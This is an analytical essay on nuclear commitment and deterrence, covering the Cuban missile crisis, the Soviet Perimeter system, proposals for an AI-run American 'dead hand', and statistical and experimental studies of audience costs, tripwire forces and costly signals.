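During the Cuban crisis, American military leaders were planning to bomb and invade the island. An invasion would have been more dangerous than Washington knew. About 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and they had short-range nuclear weapons. O'Brien (2019) reports in *Whither Skynet?* that American intelligence photographed the cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963.

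The two leaders settled by leaving each other a way out. Kennedy had committed himself to getting the missiles out of Cuba but had been careful not to commit himself to particular terms. He publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the missiles left. Privately, his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would also go within four or five months if Moscow kept the deal secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October. In 1987 Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, disclosed that the president had prepared a further concession, in which the UN secretary-general would have publicly proposed trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba.

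Reiter argues that states rarely tie their hands, and that when they do, they do so as little as possible. He considers the Cuban missile crisis and the other major Cold War crises much less dangerous than most people believe. In his view, states do not deliberately create risks of accidental war, and fear of such a war has almost never made an opponent give way. He adds that better aerial reconnaissance and electronic communications made accidental escalation much less likely after 1945. The secret bargain and Kennedy's restraint over the U-2 both support his account.

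The incidents of 27 October are the main evidence on the other side. A leader who keeps his options open can still lose control of a submarine he can't reach. Reconnaissance had photographed the *Aleksandrovsk*, but its cargo wasn't identified in time. Messages between Moscow and Washington took hours, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. Reiter may be right that neither leader wanted to create a risk of accidental war, but that doesn't mean the risk was small.

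The peaceful ending doesn't settle how dangerous the crisis was, either. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Suppose a historian initially considers it equally likely that the risk was one in three or one in a hundred. Learning that the crisis ended peacefully should lower the probability of the one-in-three estimate from 50% to about 40%. The argument therefore has to rest mostly on what happened during the crisis, and on how many further steps each incident would have needed to become a war.

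### Perimeter and the false alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, in the 1980s to ensure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If the link was down, the leaders were presumed dead, and the system passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

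According to Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, the Perimeter system first waited a set time for a signal from senior commanders. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) states that the bunker held three officers, whose task was to launch small command rockets that would fly across the country and set off the remaining missiles.

Perimeter was less automatic than the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, because leaders had to switch it on and someone in the bunker still had to act. Reiter concludes that it did not give computers the ability to start a nuclear war. But its human element was weak, because the people in the bunker would have had sensor readings and a silent telephone line, with nobody to ask what had happened. Perimeter also made the decision much harder to reverse as an attack went on. Leaders who were alive and in contact could stop it, but if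 an accident or a technical failure cut them off, they could not.

The best argument for Perimeter is that it gave leaders time. A leader who fears the first missiles will kill him has a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives. Suppose he thinks a warning is 10% likely to be real. If he launches, there is a 90% chance he has started a nuclear war by mistake. If he waits and has no backup, there is a 10% chance an attacker will destroy his command and escape retaliation. A system that would retaliate four times out of five reduces that chance to 2%, so he has less reason to hurry. Depp and Scharre accept that the designers intended this effect, but warn that the system could also make it easier for an accident to lead to nuclear war.

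Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders even if no foreigner knew about it, but it could deter an American attack only if Washington knew it existed. Moscow did not announce the system during the Cold War, which suggests either that deterrence was not its main purpose or that the Soviets neglected Kahn's condition that the opponent must see the commitment. No Soviet leader is known to have faced a serious warning of attack with Perimeter switched on, so whether it would have led anyone to wait is untested.

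A false alarm shortly before Perimeter entered service shows why waiting matters. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly suspected a malfunction, because five missiles was a strangely small attack and ground radars had not detected them. Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command, while Depp and Scharre write that he reported it as a malfunction. In both accounts, he kept the false warning from reaching the leadership as a genuine one.

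It is hard to know what would have happened if Petrov had judged differently. He could not launch anything, and the officers above him could have doubted the report themselves. But they would have had only minutes to decide, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

The 1983 Petrov incident is a strong argument against a machine that launches on warning, though people often cite it against any dead hand. Perimeter, as these sources describe it, would not have responded to that alarm, because nothing had exploded. It was vulnerable to different errors, such as a nuclear accident on Soviet soil combined with a communications failure during a crisis.

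### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed a system without that protection in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. A land-based Soviet missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might take six. They suggested that the president choose responses in advance and that artificial intelligence detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct it.

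Lowther and McGiffin considered other solutions and thought each had serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, which would mean accepting that many Americans would die before it responded. It could attack first on strong evidence that an attack was coming. Or it could place its own missiles close to its rivals, hoping that shared danger would lead them to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that they mainly wanted the government to address the shrinking time to respond, whichever solution it chose.

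As Field observed, such a system wouldn't necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. It would assess the incoming threat itself, which makes it vulnerable to the kind of alarm that Petrov rejected. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Field interviewed, pointed out that no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so engineers would have to train the software on simulated data. He also thought that the United States could accept some delay because it could retaliate after an attack.

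O'Brien challenged the premise. Russia's new glide vehicles are slower than ordinary long-range missiles over a long flight, so they give the president more time, though they make it harder to tell where the warhead will land. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington from offshore for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack on the capital can't destroy them. O'Brien preferred cheaper ways of preserving command, such as mobile command posts, or sealed orders that a submarine captain opens if the government has been destroyed.

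His argument is persuasive against the claim that time has run out. It is less complete against the worry, which the Soviets shared, that an attack might kill the president before he could give an order. But sealed orders also deal with that danger, and they leave a person to decide whether the war is real.

Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In their revised design, the system would normally run in a manual mode that sped up detection and reminded the president of his earlier choices. In a crisis, he could switch it to automatic and tell the adversary that he had. Several differently designed algorithms would have to produce the same assessment before it went forward, and a person would step in if their assessments differed.

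This is a clearer case of tying hands than Perimeter, since its purpose in a crisis is to be announced. It also has the weakness of most announcements. The adversary can't see the switch, and knows that a president who moved it to automatic can move it back. A president who really does leave it on automatic takes the full risk of a false alarm, whether or not the adversary believes him. (Schwartz and Horowitz have tested whether people find automated threats more believable.)

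Agreement between algorithms helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes one harmless event in 100 for an attack. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong one time in a million. If a tenth of each one's errors come from a shared cause, such as a gap in the simulated training data, all three will be wrong about one time in a thousand. The person assigned to resolve disagreements would never hear about those cases, because the algorithms would agree. An enemy might arrange such a failure, since adversaries have every reason to feed false data to sensors before a crisis, as O'Brien noted.

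### What case studies can show about beliefs

The most useful records of these crises date from before the participants knew the outcome. Bethmann's telegram to Vienna and Kennedy's remark about his September pledge are better evidence than anything either man could have said afterwards. Bethmann spoke of a preventive war more than three years into that war, when he had reasons to blame the generals.

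Even a record from the time can mislead. Trachtenberg relates that Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the Russian war minister, took a hard line in official meetings in July 1914 but made sure through informal channels that Sazonov knew how weak Russia was. A historian with only the minutes would get his beliefs backwards. Governments also withhold evidence from historians. The French Foreign Ministry kept a report of Serbian eagerness for war out of its published documents, and American officials denied the bargain over Turkey for years. Anyone who studied the Cuban crisis in the 1960s would have concluded that firmness won, and might have applied that lesson in the next crisis.

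Studying only crises can also mislead, because it leaves out disputes in which a commitment deterred a challenge. Suppose governments make binding commitments in 100 disputes. In 90 of them, the rival never mounts a challenge. The other ten become crises, and four end in war. In another 100 similar disputes, governments make no commitment, and 40 become crises, of which ten end in war. The commitments prevented six wars, but someone who studied only the crises would conclude that commitments are dangerous, because 40% of the crises with commitments ended in war, compared with 25% of those without.

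Crises that ended peacefully offer a partial remedy. The moderator of a discussion in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) notes that the powers had managed earlier Balkan crises without a general war. During one of them, in December 1912, Britain warned Germany in good time and Germany held back. Comparing that crisis with July 1914 suggests that Grey's delay in warning Germany in 1914 mattered. But Russia had become stronger and less willing to compromise by then, so the timing of the warning was not the only difference.

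The historical record of automatic nuclear devices is biased in the opposite direction. If one had caused a full-scale war, few historians would be left to write about it, so almost any history of these devices will be a history of near misses. Successful deterrence is even harder to find in archives. If a government never considers attacking because a rival's commitment makes it pointless, it has no reason to hold meetings that would leave a record.

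## Studies across many crises, alliances and troop deployments

Data sets covering many disputes, alliances or deployments can include the years without a crisis, which crisis histories leave out. Researchers have used them to study how often governments bind themselves and whether those that do face fewer attacks. Both are hard to measure, because a government that looks bound may still be able to back out.

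### How often states tie their hands

Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, argues that governments almost never bind themselves to fight. An inescapable commitment is more credible, but it can drag the country into what Reiter calls the wrong war, one it should have stayed out of. Since a nuclear war could destroy the country, leaders accept some doubt about their threats so that they can still back down. When they want to look more serious, they prefer to sink costs. Leaders in Fearon's model do better by tying their hands, but they know what penalty they are accepting and what would trigger it.

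Reiter does not claim that tying hands never works. In his view, leaders avoid some of these devices because they really would bind.

Even alliance treaties have loopholes. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets a member argue that staying out of a war would not break it. Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, list some of those in American treaties. Some treaties cover only a certain area, some let each government decide how much help is appropriate, and some require action only if Congress declares war. A government that wants to bind itself more tightly can say publicly how it reads the treaty, but Reiter finds that governments do this rarely and with care.

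Reiter's main exception is Vietnam. The Manila Pact was a 1954 treaty for the defence of South-East Asia. Reiter recounts in his chapter *The Flexibility of America's Cold War Alliances* that four administrations used the pact's flexible wording to stay out of conflicts involving Laos, Pakistan or South Vietnam, and that President Johnson used it to stay out of the 1965 war between India and Pakistan. Yet the same pact led Johnson to intervene in Vietnam, although he knew that its wording allowed him to stay out.

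Reiter treats that decision as an outlier, which seems fair as a description of American policy, but it was a serious problem for a rival trying to predict that policy. A planner in Hanoi who had read the treaty and watched what Washington did about Laos would have had good reason to expect the Americans to stay out. The treaty's loose wording protected the United States from several wars, but it also made it harder for others to predict when the country would fight.

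Reiter's chapter *Brinkmanship* similarly concludes that since 1945 almost no crisis has escalated to a war that no leader chose. In the few that did, no state was deliberately risking such a war to make a threat believable. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* also concludes that truly inadvertent wars are rare. In July 2025, Reiter applied the argument to that year's fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States. Iran fired at an American base that it knew had missile defences and did not launch more dangerous attacks on American warships in the Persian Gulf, and the United States limited its own strikes. He concluded that the conflict stayed limited because all the parties wanted to limit it and could.

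### How Reiter tests the claim

Most studies across many cases test for correlations between variables. Reiter claims that a certain kind of behaviour hardly ever occurs, so he searches the period since 1945 for examples of it. He looks for escape clauses in treaties and for wars that nobody ordered. For troop deployments and military encounters, he relies heavily on archives to establish what leaders intended.

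A count of inadvertent wars would find none even if brinkmanship worked, provided that it frightened its targets into giving way before anything went wrong. Reiter therefore searched two data sets of attempts at coercion involving nuclear-armed states for any success that brinkmanship could explain. He found only the Cuban missile crisis, which it could explain only in part. His search addresses the problem well for open attempts to make a rival concede something, but it does not cover a rival who never starts a dispute because the situation already looks too dangerous.

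A leader's intentions do not show whether a commitment binds. Kennedy's warning about Cuba in September 1962 made it damaging for him to do nothing, though he had not expected that effect. A search for leaders who deliberately tied their own hands would miss this case.

How often allies break their promises also depends on what counts as a broken promise. Allowing for the flexible wording of treaties, Reiter finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945. But according to a report by the Norwegian Defense Research Establishment (FFI), recent studies have found that allies honour their commitments at a low rate. Both findings could be right if allies often stay out of wars and their treaties usually let them. A government deciding whether to attack, however, cares more about whether its target's ally will fight than about whether the treaty lets that ally stay out.

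The absence of accidental wars also doesn't show that the risk is low. Suppose there have been 30 crises between nuclear-armed rivals since 1945, and none has led to a war that nobody chose. If the true risk were 5% per crisis, a clean record would still occur 21% of the time, and another 30 crises would bring a 79% chance of at least one such war. The record is good evidence against a risk of 20% per crisis, but only weak evidence against 5%, which would still be a serious risk.

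Gleditsch, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Peace Research*, largely accepts Reiter's reading of the record and raises none of these objections. He suggests that researchers might do better to study when leaders win support for staying out of wars.

If Reiter is right, the effect of truly binding commitments on miscalculation will be very hard to observe. Suppose that only five commitments since 1945 were impossible to back out of, and that each was made in a dispute with a 10% chance of war. The chance that none of the five disputes led to war would be 77% if binding commitments halved the risk and 59% if they made no difference, so historians could hardly tell which was true. The five disputes would also be atypical, because cautious leaders would have bound themselves where they thought war least likely.

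Most of the commitments that researchers can count therefore leave some way out. Evidence about them can show whether a public promise helps, but may be a poor guide to a device that nobody can switch off.

### Estimating a penalty that leaders rarely pay

Researchers can't find clear examples of leaders whom the public punished for backing down, which Gleditsch calls a red flag for the theory of audience costs. But leaders who expect punishment will try not to back down, so the threat of it could influence many crises even if the public rarely punishes anyone.

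Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence. Statistical studies often used democracy scores to stand in for audience costs, and case studies, such as Snyder and Borghard's in 2011, used those scores to select cases. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco instead estimated each country's audience cost from its behaviour. They used monthly records of 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007, and classed each country's conduct towards the other as peaceful, a crisis-level act such as a threat, or an attack. They then calculated the penalty for backing down first that best explained how often each country started and abandoned disputes, given its rivals' behaviour.

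Their method allowed for the possibility that some countries gain by backing down, but every estimate was a penalty. Democracies had larger penalties on average, with many exceptions. The penalties for South Korea, Israel and India were moderate for democracies, perhaps because voters in a country with a dangerous neighbour give their leaders more freedom. The estimates correlated at only 0.18 with a standard democracy score, which suggests that studies using democracy as a stand-in for audience costs measured them poorly.

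Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco used the fitted model to calculate what would happen if one country's audience cost rose. Each pair appears twice in the table, once with each country as A.

| Effect of a higher audience cost for A | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A starts disputes more often | 81% |
| A backs down less often | 78% |
| B backs down more often | 75% |
| B starts disputes less often | 84% |
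| Peace is more likely in the long run | 65% |

A country with higher audience costs finds it harder to back down, so it can expect its rival to give way and starts more disputes. This contradicts several earlier studies, which found that audience costs make leaders more cautious about starting disputes. But the rival also becomes more cautious, and in about two-thirds of cases this is enough to make peace more likely overall. If both countries' audience costs rise by the same amount, peace becomes more likely in 80% of pairs of countries.

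These percentages show how common each effect is, not how large, so they don't mean that a higher audience cost would make peace 65% more likely. In about a third of cases, raising one country's audience cost makes peace less likely. The model also assumes that each country knows the other's audience cost, so neither can underestimate how hard the other would find it to back down. That mistake led to war in the earlier example of a doubted pledge. The result is therefore some evidence that commitments favour peace when rivals understand them, but it can't show how often rivals understand them.

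The raw data also suggest that a pledge made during a crisis may often come too late. Attacks followed a peaceful month about five times as often as they followed a month of crisis. Some of these attacks will have come after a threat made earlier in the month of the attack. Even so, many victims probably had little time to make a public commitment, and their attackers had little time to consider it.

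### Treaties and nuclear weapons abroad

A state can also commit itself long before any crisis. A nuclear power can protect an ally by publicly promising to defend it, which ties the nuclear power's hands to some degree, or by paying to station nuclear weapons there. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) compared these two methods in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*. They identified all 23 publicly known deployments of nuclear weapons to foreign countries between 1945 and 2000, and asked whether the host countries were attacked less often than other countries.

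The study's summary, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, reports that deploying nuclear weapons in allied countries had no effect on the likelihood of attack, since the difference between hosts and other countries was statistically negligible. But it reports that having a nuclear-armed ally was one of the best protections against attack, and far more effective than an ordinary alliance.

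With only 23 deployments, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose each host kept the weapons for 15 years and would otherwise have faced a 2% chance of attack each year. On average, there would be about seven attacks in all if the weapons had no deterrent effect, and three or four if they halved the risk. But even if the weapons did nothing, there would be three or fewer attacks about 9% of the time, so a researcher who saw only three couldn't be confident that the weapons had helped.

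The finding about alliances is harder to explain away, but it doesn't necessarily mean that treaties deter by tying hands. Reiter thinks alliances matter mainly because they let armies plan and train together in peacetime, which makes the allies stronger. If so, a treaty could deter an attack without making anyone surer that the ally would fight. Reiter also thinks signatories could escape the treaties in the study that seem to have deterred attacks, which suggests that deterrence may not require irreversible commitments.

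### Small garrisons and large ones

Tripwire forces are a harder test of Schelling's argument, because they can deter only by making a larger response more likely. Reiter and Poast doubt that they do this. They point out that the American public did not demand a wider war after American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, and that the government later withdrew from both. After German attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people in October 1941, President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%.

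Those losses may be a poor guide to what would have followed the destruction of the garrison in West Berlin, a city that the United States had repeatedly promised to defend. But Reiter and Poast also argue that even an attacker who expects a response may strike, hoping to take the territory before help arrives. The defender would then have to attack prepared positions to retake it, and might decide not to. Reiter and Poast raise this worry about NATO's battalions in the Baltic states.

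They support their argument with three cases and no statistical sample. North Korea did not attack in 1949, when a substantial American force was in the South, but did in June 1950, when only a small one remained. The larger force may have deterred an attack, but the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists had won in China in the meantime, and either event could have made an attack look safer. The United States did send an army after the invasion. If North Korea's leaders had expected it not to, the small force had failed to correct their miscalculation about American resolve.

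The third case is hypothetical. Reiter and Poast argue that if Britain had stationed a large enough army in Belgium before July 1914, Germany would not have attacked and there would have been no world war. Such an army would have made Britain's position clearer than Grey's late warnings did. But German leaders already feared that their enemies were closing in, and a British army near their border might have given them another reason to fight soon.

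Reiter and Poast conclude that "more is better" when a state sends troops abroad. Unlike a tripwire, a force that can stop an invasion deters by making the attack likely to fail, whatever the attacker thinks about the defender's resolve. But researchers disagree about how well large forces deter. The Stimson Center's *Fast Deployments Deter Better Than Bases* cites research that found permanent American deployments do little to deter aggression. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, argue that lasting deployments on an ally's territory make a promise to defend it more believable. Keeping forces nearby instead leaves the United States more options, but makes others less certain what it will do.

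### Attacks that never happened

Governments don't make commitments at random, which makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose some of a great power's allies face a 10% chance of attack each year and the rest face a 2% chance. The great power sends troops to the allies in more danger, which halves their risk to 5%. Those allies are still attacked two and a half times as often as the ones without troops, so a simple comparison would make the troops appear to provoke attacks. Researchers can adjust for dangers they can measure, such as a powerful neighbour, but not for a warning that only the great power and its ally knew about.

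The bias can also make promises look more effective than they are. If leaders are as afraid of the wrong war as Reiter believes, they will prefer promises they don't expect to have to keep. Their allies would then suffer few attacks even if the promises deterred nobody.

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann examined more than 200 cases in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour. They found that nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than others, even when they had more nuclear weapons than their opponents. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, nuclear-armed states got their way without using force in only ten of the 210 cases.

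Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this result by arguing that carrying out a nuclear threat would usually harm the threatening state too much for anyone to believe the threat. But some targets might give in to a nuclear power before it makes any threat, leaving only the more stubborn targets in the data. Threats by non-nuclear states also tend to reach the more stubborn targets, so this objection explains the result only if fear of nuclear weapons makes more of the less stubborn targets give in early, and nobody can check that from a list of threats.

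Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco partly addressed the problem by including peaceful months as well as disputes. However, they studied only pairs of countries with at least one recorded dispute, so their data omit any pair that a commitment kept from ever having one.

Archives can sometimes show whether there was an attack to deter. Schelling regarded West Berlin as a great success for the tripwire because the Soviet Union never invaded. Reiter and Poast report that Soviet and East German leaders did not discuss an invasion even as a contingency. They worried about the East German economy and the flow of refugees, and considered closing access to West Berlin. In the summer of 1961, before closing the border, they debated whether their own forces could deter NATO from reacting, so they clearly took the Western commitment seriously. But the records don't show that they would have invaded without it.

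## Experiments with bargainers, citizens and legislators

Governments choose when to bind themselves, but experimenters can randomly assign who faces a commitment. The experiments are less realistic, however, since their subjects are usually students dividing a few euros or citizens answering questions about an invented crisis.

### What senders mean and what receivers infer

In signalling models, a rival who sees a costly threat infers the sender's resolve from their willingness to pay for it. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested whether people reason this way. One player, the sender, could sink a cost to back up a threat, and the receiver then decided whether to give way. Quek randomly gave some senders high resolve. They sank costs more often than the other senders, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not respond as the senders expected. Threats that cost nothing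 deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory, and threats the sender had paid for did no better.

Quek calls this a sender–receiver gap. The paid threat cost little, 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but in equilibrium only resolved senders would have paid for it, so a receiver who followed the theory would have taken the payment as proof of resolve. A government in the sender's position might think it had made its resolve clear while its rival still suspected a bluff.

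A larger payment might be harder to ignore. Quek (2020) varied the cost in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. He also argued that political scientists had overlooked two kinds of signal, and he sorted signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on carrying out the threat.

| | Cost is the same either way | Cost depends on carrying out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
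| Sender pays later | Instalment cost | Tied hands |

A nuclear base in an ally's territory combines two kinds of cost. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it each year is an instalment cost. A rival may give less weight to the instalments than to money already spent, because they lie in the future and the state running the base might stop paying.

A reducible cost is one that the sender has already incurred but can offset by carrying out the threat. For example, a government that evacuates civilians from a disputed border pays for the evacuation at once, but a war would then do it less harm. Quek points to the evacuation of American families from the naval base at Guantanamo, which Kennedy announced on 22 October 1962. Khrushchev also received a Soviet military intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, shortly before he wrote to propose a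 settlement on 26 October. Unlike the mobilisation in Slantchev's model, neither measure made the United States more likely to win a war.

In December 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a dispute in which Country X threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a territory. Each respondent read about one type of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

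| Signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made threats more believable than free ones, although the difference for instalment costs was small enough to be due to chance. A low cost helped only if it was reducible. With the other three signals, a low cost made threats slightly less believable. This drop could also be due to chance, but it fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. It may also explain the gap in the earlier experiments, which used the same low cost. Receivers seem to have judged threats by the size of the payment, although in theory they should have considered whether a bluffer would have made it.

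Quek concludes that reducible costs are unusual because they work even when they are low. His figures give some reason to doubt this. All four free threats describe the same situation, in which X incurs no cost whatever it does, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That difference is nearly three times the effect of a high tied-hands cost, so the wording alone must have had a large effect.

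The reducible and tied-hands signals also leave X with the same choice once Z has refused to withdraw. With either signal at a cost of 10, X breaks even if it carries out its threat and ends up 10 worse off if it drops it. Respondents rated the two almost equally, at 4.95 and 4.91, and rated the versions that cost 2 at 4.04 and 4.18. Reducible costs look more effective mainly because respondents in the reducible-cost experiment were so sceptical of the threat that carried no cost. It is safer to conclude that people find a threat more believable when abandoning it would leave the threatener much worse off.

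Quek told his respondents exactly what the signal cost. A real rival has to estimate the cost, and may also draw conclusions about the sender's intentions that Quek's question could not detect. The American air force general Carl Spaatz argued that a Soviet programme of civilian shelters could be one of the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions. A government that builds shelters to show it will defend what it has might therefore convince its rival that it is preparing to attack.

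Part of the difficulty is that receivers react differently to the same signal. In an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that the legislators' foreign policy dispositions affected how believable they found a signal, but their military or political experience did not. A signal that would convince the leader who sends it may therefore not convince someone with a different outlook.

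Leaders also tend to interpret signals with the help of advisers. Kertzer describes a large experiment in which groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, but changed them less when given new information. A high initial estimate protects a group against underestimating its rival. But a rival's later commitment may do little to raise an estimate that was too low from the start, like that of the American officials who doubted that China would fight in Korea.

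### Dividing twelve euros

Chlaß and Miettinen studied commitments that a computer enforced, so nobody could doubt them. They paired up 288 students in Jena, Germany, and had each pair divide €12. A proposer suggested a split, and a responder accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

Each student played one of three versions. In the version without commitment, the responder sets the lowest offer she will accept, and the proposer makes his offer without seeing it. With responder commitment, the proposer sees her minimum before he makes an offer, and the computer rejects anything below it. With commitment by both, the players set their minimums at the same time, and each sees the other's before the proposer makes his offer. Students kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new opponent in each.

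If everyone cares only about money, a responder who can't commit should accept any offer, so the proposer should take all €12. If she can commit, she should demand €10, leaving the proposer the €2 he would get without a deal. Theory predicts the same result when both can commit, as long as the proposer is at least slightly unsure what she will demand, because he then does best not to commit. If he binds himself to take at least €6 and she has demanded €7, they can't agree and he gets €2. If he had waited, he could have offered her €7 and kept €5.

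In practice, no responder committed to €10. Their average commitment was about €6, half the money. Seven proposers, by contrast, tried a total of 39 times to keep €10 or more. When both sides could commit, proposers did so too, although they could not gain by it. By the last rounds of that version, almost everyone committed to €5 or €6, and nearly every pair reached a deal.

By the end, pairs were about 21 percentage points more likely to agree when the responder could commit than when neither player could, and 26 points more likely when both could. Responders who could commit also earned over €2 more than those who couldn't, while proposers earned about the same in all three versions. The responders' gains therefore came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed.

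Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the restraint to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. A responder who could have left the proposer with almost nothing, but asks for only half, invites the proposer to return the favour. They argue that dislike of unequal shares alone doesn't explain why responders with the power to commit asked for less than proposers kept when proposers held the advantage.

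Part of the improvement may have a simpler cause, which is that commitment puts the other player's minimum on the proposer's screen, so he can't misjudge it. Without commitment, he might offer €4 to someone who won't accept less than €5 and lose the deal. Schelling's argument for commitment applies the same reasoning on a larger scale.

The results also cast doubt on an assumption behind the more pessimistic bargaining models. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, for instance, a negotiator who tries to commit demands the whole prize, which is why conflict occurs with probability *q*². The students could have made extreme demands, but they mostly claimed about half. If negotiators generally behave like this, incompatible commitments will be rarer than that model implies. The students' results look more like the peaceful equilibrium in Tarar and Leventoğlu's model.

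This experiment doesn't test the *q*² result, which depends on attempts at commitment that might fail, because the computer's attempts never failed. Commitments also appeared on both screens, so nobody could overlook or misread them. Two governments that announce their demands before hearing each other's risk making incompatible demands. The experiment reduced this risk to choosing numbers that added up to more than 12.

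The stakes were also low. Half the students took home €11 or less, and a failed deal cost a pair €10 at most. The students could also practise 15 times, which governments can't do before a nuclear crisis. When both students in a pair could commit, the rate of agreement rose by about two percentage points a round, so much of the agreement at the end came from practice.

More than one way of dividing the €12 could seem fair. An equal split gives each side €6. But the proposer gets €2 if there is no deal, so the pair gain only €10 by agreeing, and dividing that gain equally gives the proposer €7 and the responder €5. A proposer who insisted on €7 would deadlock with a responder who insisted on €6, much as Kokotajlo's two AIs do with their different ideas of fairness. The students mostly avoided deadlock, but two governments disputing an island may have no midpoint as obvious as €6 to converge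 on.

Few real commitments are as absolute as the computer's. Chen and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Chlaß and Miettinen summarise, let responders choose both a minimum demand and the cost of backing down from it, and showed both to the proposer. Suppose a responder demands €6 but would lose only €4 by backing down. She would still gain €1 by accepting €5, so the proposer need not offer the full €6. If backing down cost her €6 or more, she would gain nothing by accepting less than €6. Proposers conceded more to fully binding demands, yet responders often chose demands that were only partly binding.

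Chen and colleagues also varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own, and found that this did not change what responders did. This is more worrying than Chlaß and Miettinen's result from Jena, because a side that ignores its rival's commitment can easily make an incompatible one. In the Jena experiment, responders made fewer ambitious demands when proposers could commit too. The two results are consistent, because people may become more cautious when they know a rival can commit, yet pay little attention to what it has committed to.

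In all these games the players' strength stays the same. Quek (2017), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested the commitment problem that arises when power is about to shift. This problem sharply increased conflict in the laboratory. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference to the level of conflict. This is some evidence that clearer signals of resolve would do little to restrain a declining power that fears the future.

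### An automated nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more believable. In September 2023 they gave 800 British citizens a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

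Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch, while others read that he had turned on an artificial intelligence system that would launch automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz expected the automated threat to be more credible because a computer would not factor in that carrying it out might be suicidal, unless somebody had programmed it to.

When the threat was automated, respondents on average thought Russia was 12.3 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. The share who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz think this support reflects Britain's treaty obligation to Estonia and a suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

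The researchers suspected that the wording might have exaggerated the effect, since a real system might let a leader override it. In February 2024 they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens and left out the sentences about who would make the final decision. In October 2024 they gave the revised version to 117 British Members of Parliament. Because this sample was small, each MP read both threats, in random order.

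| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

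The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% for each threat, but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less certain of their estimate when a machine was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that blaming an unprecedented automatic system would make a retreat easier to justify to the public.

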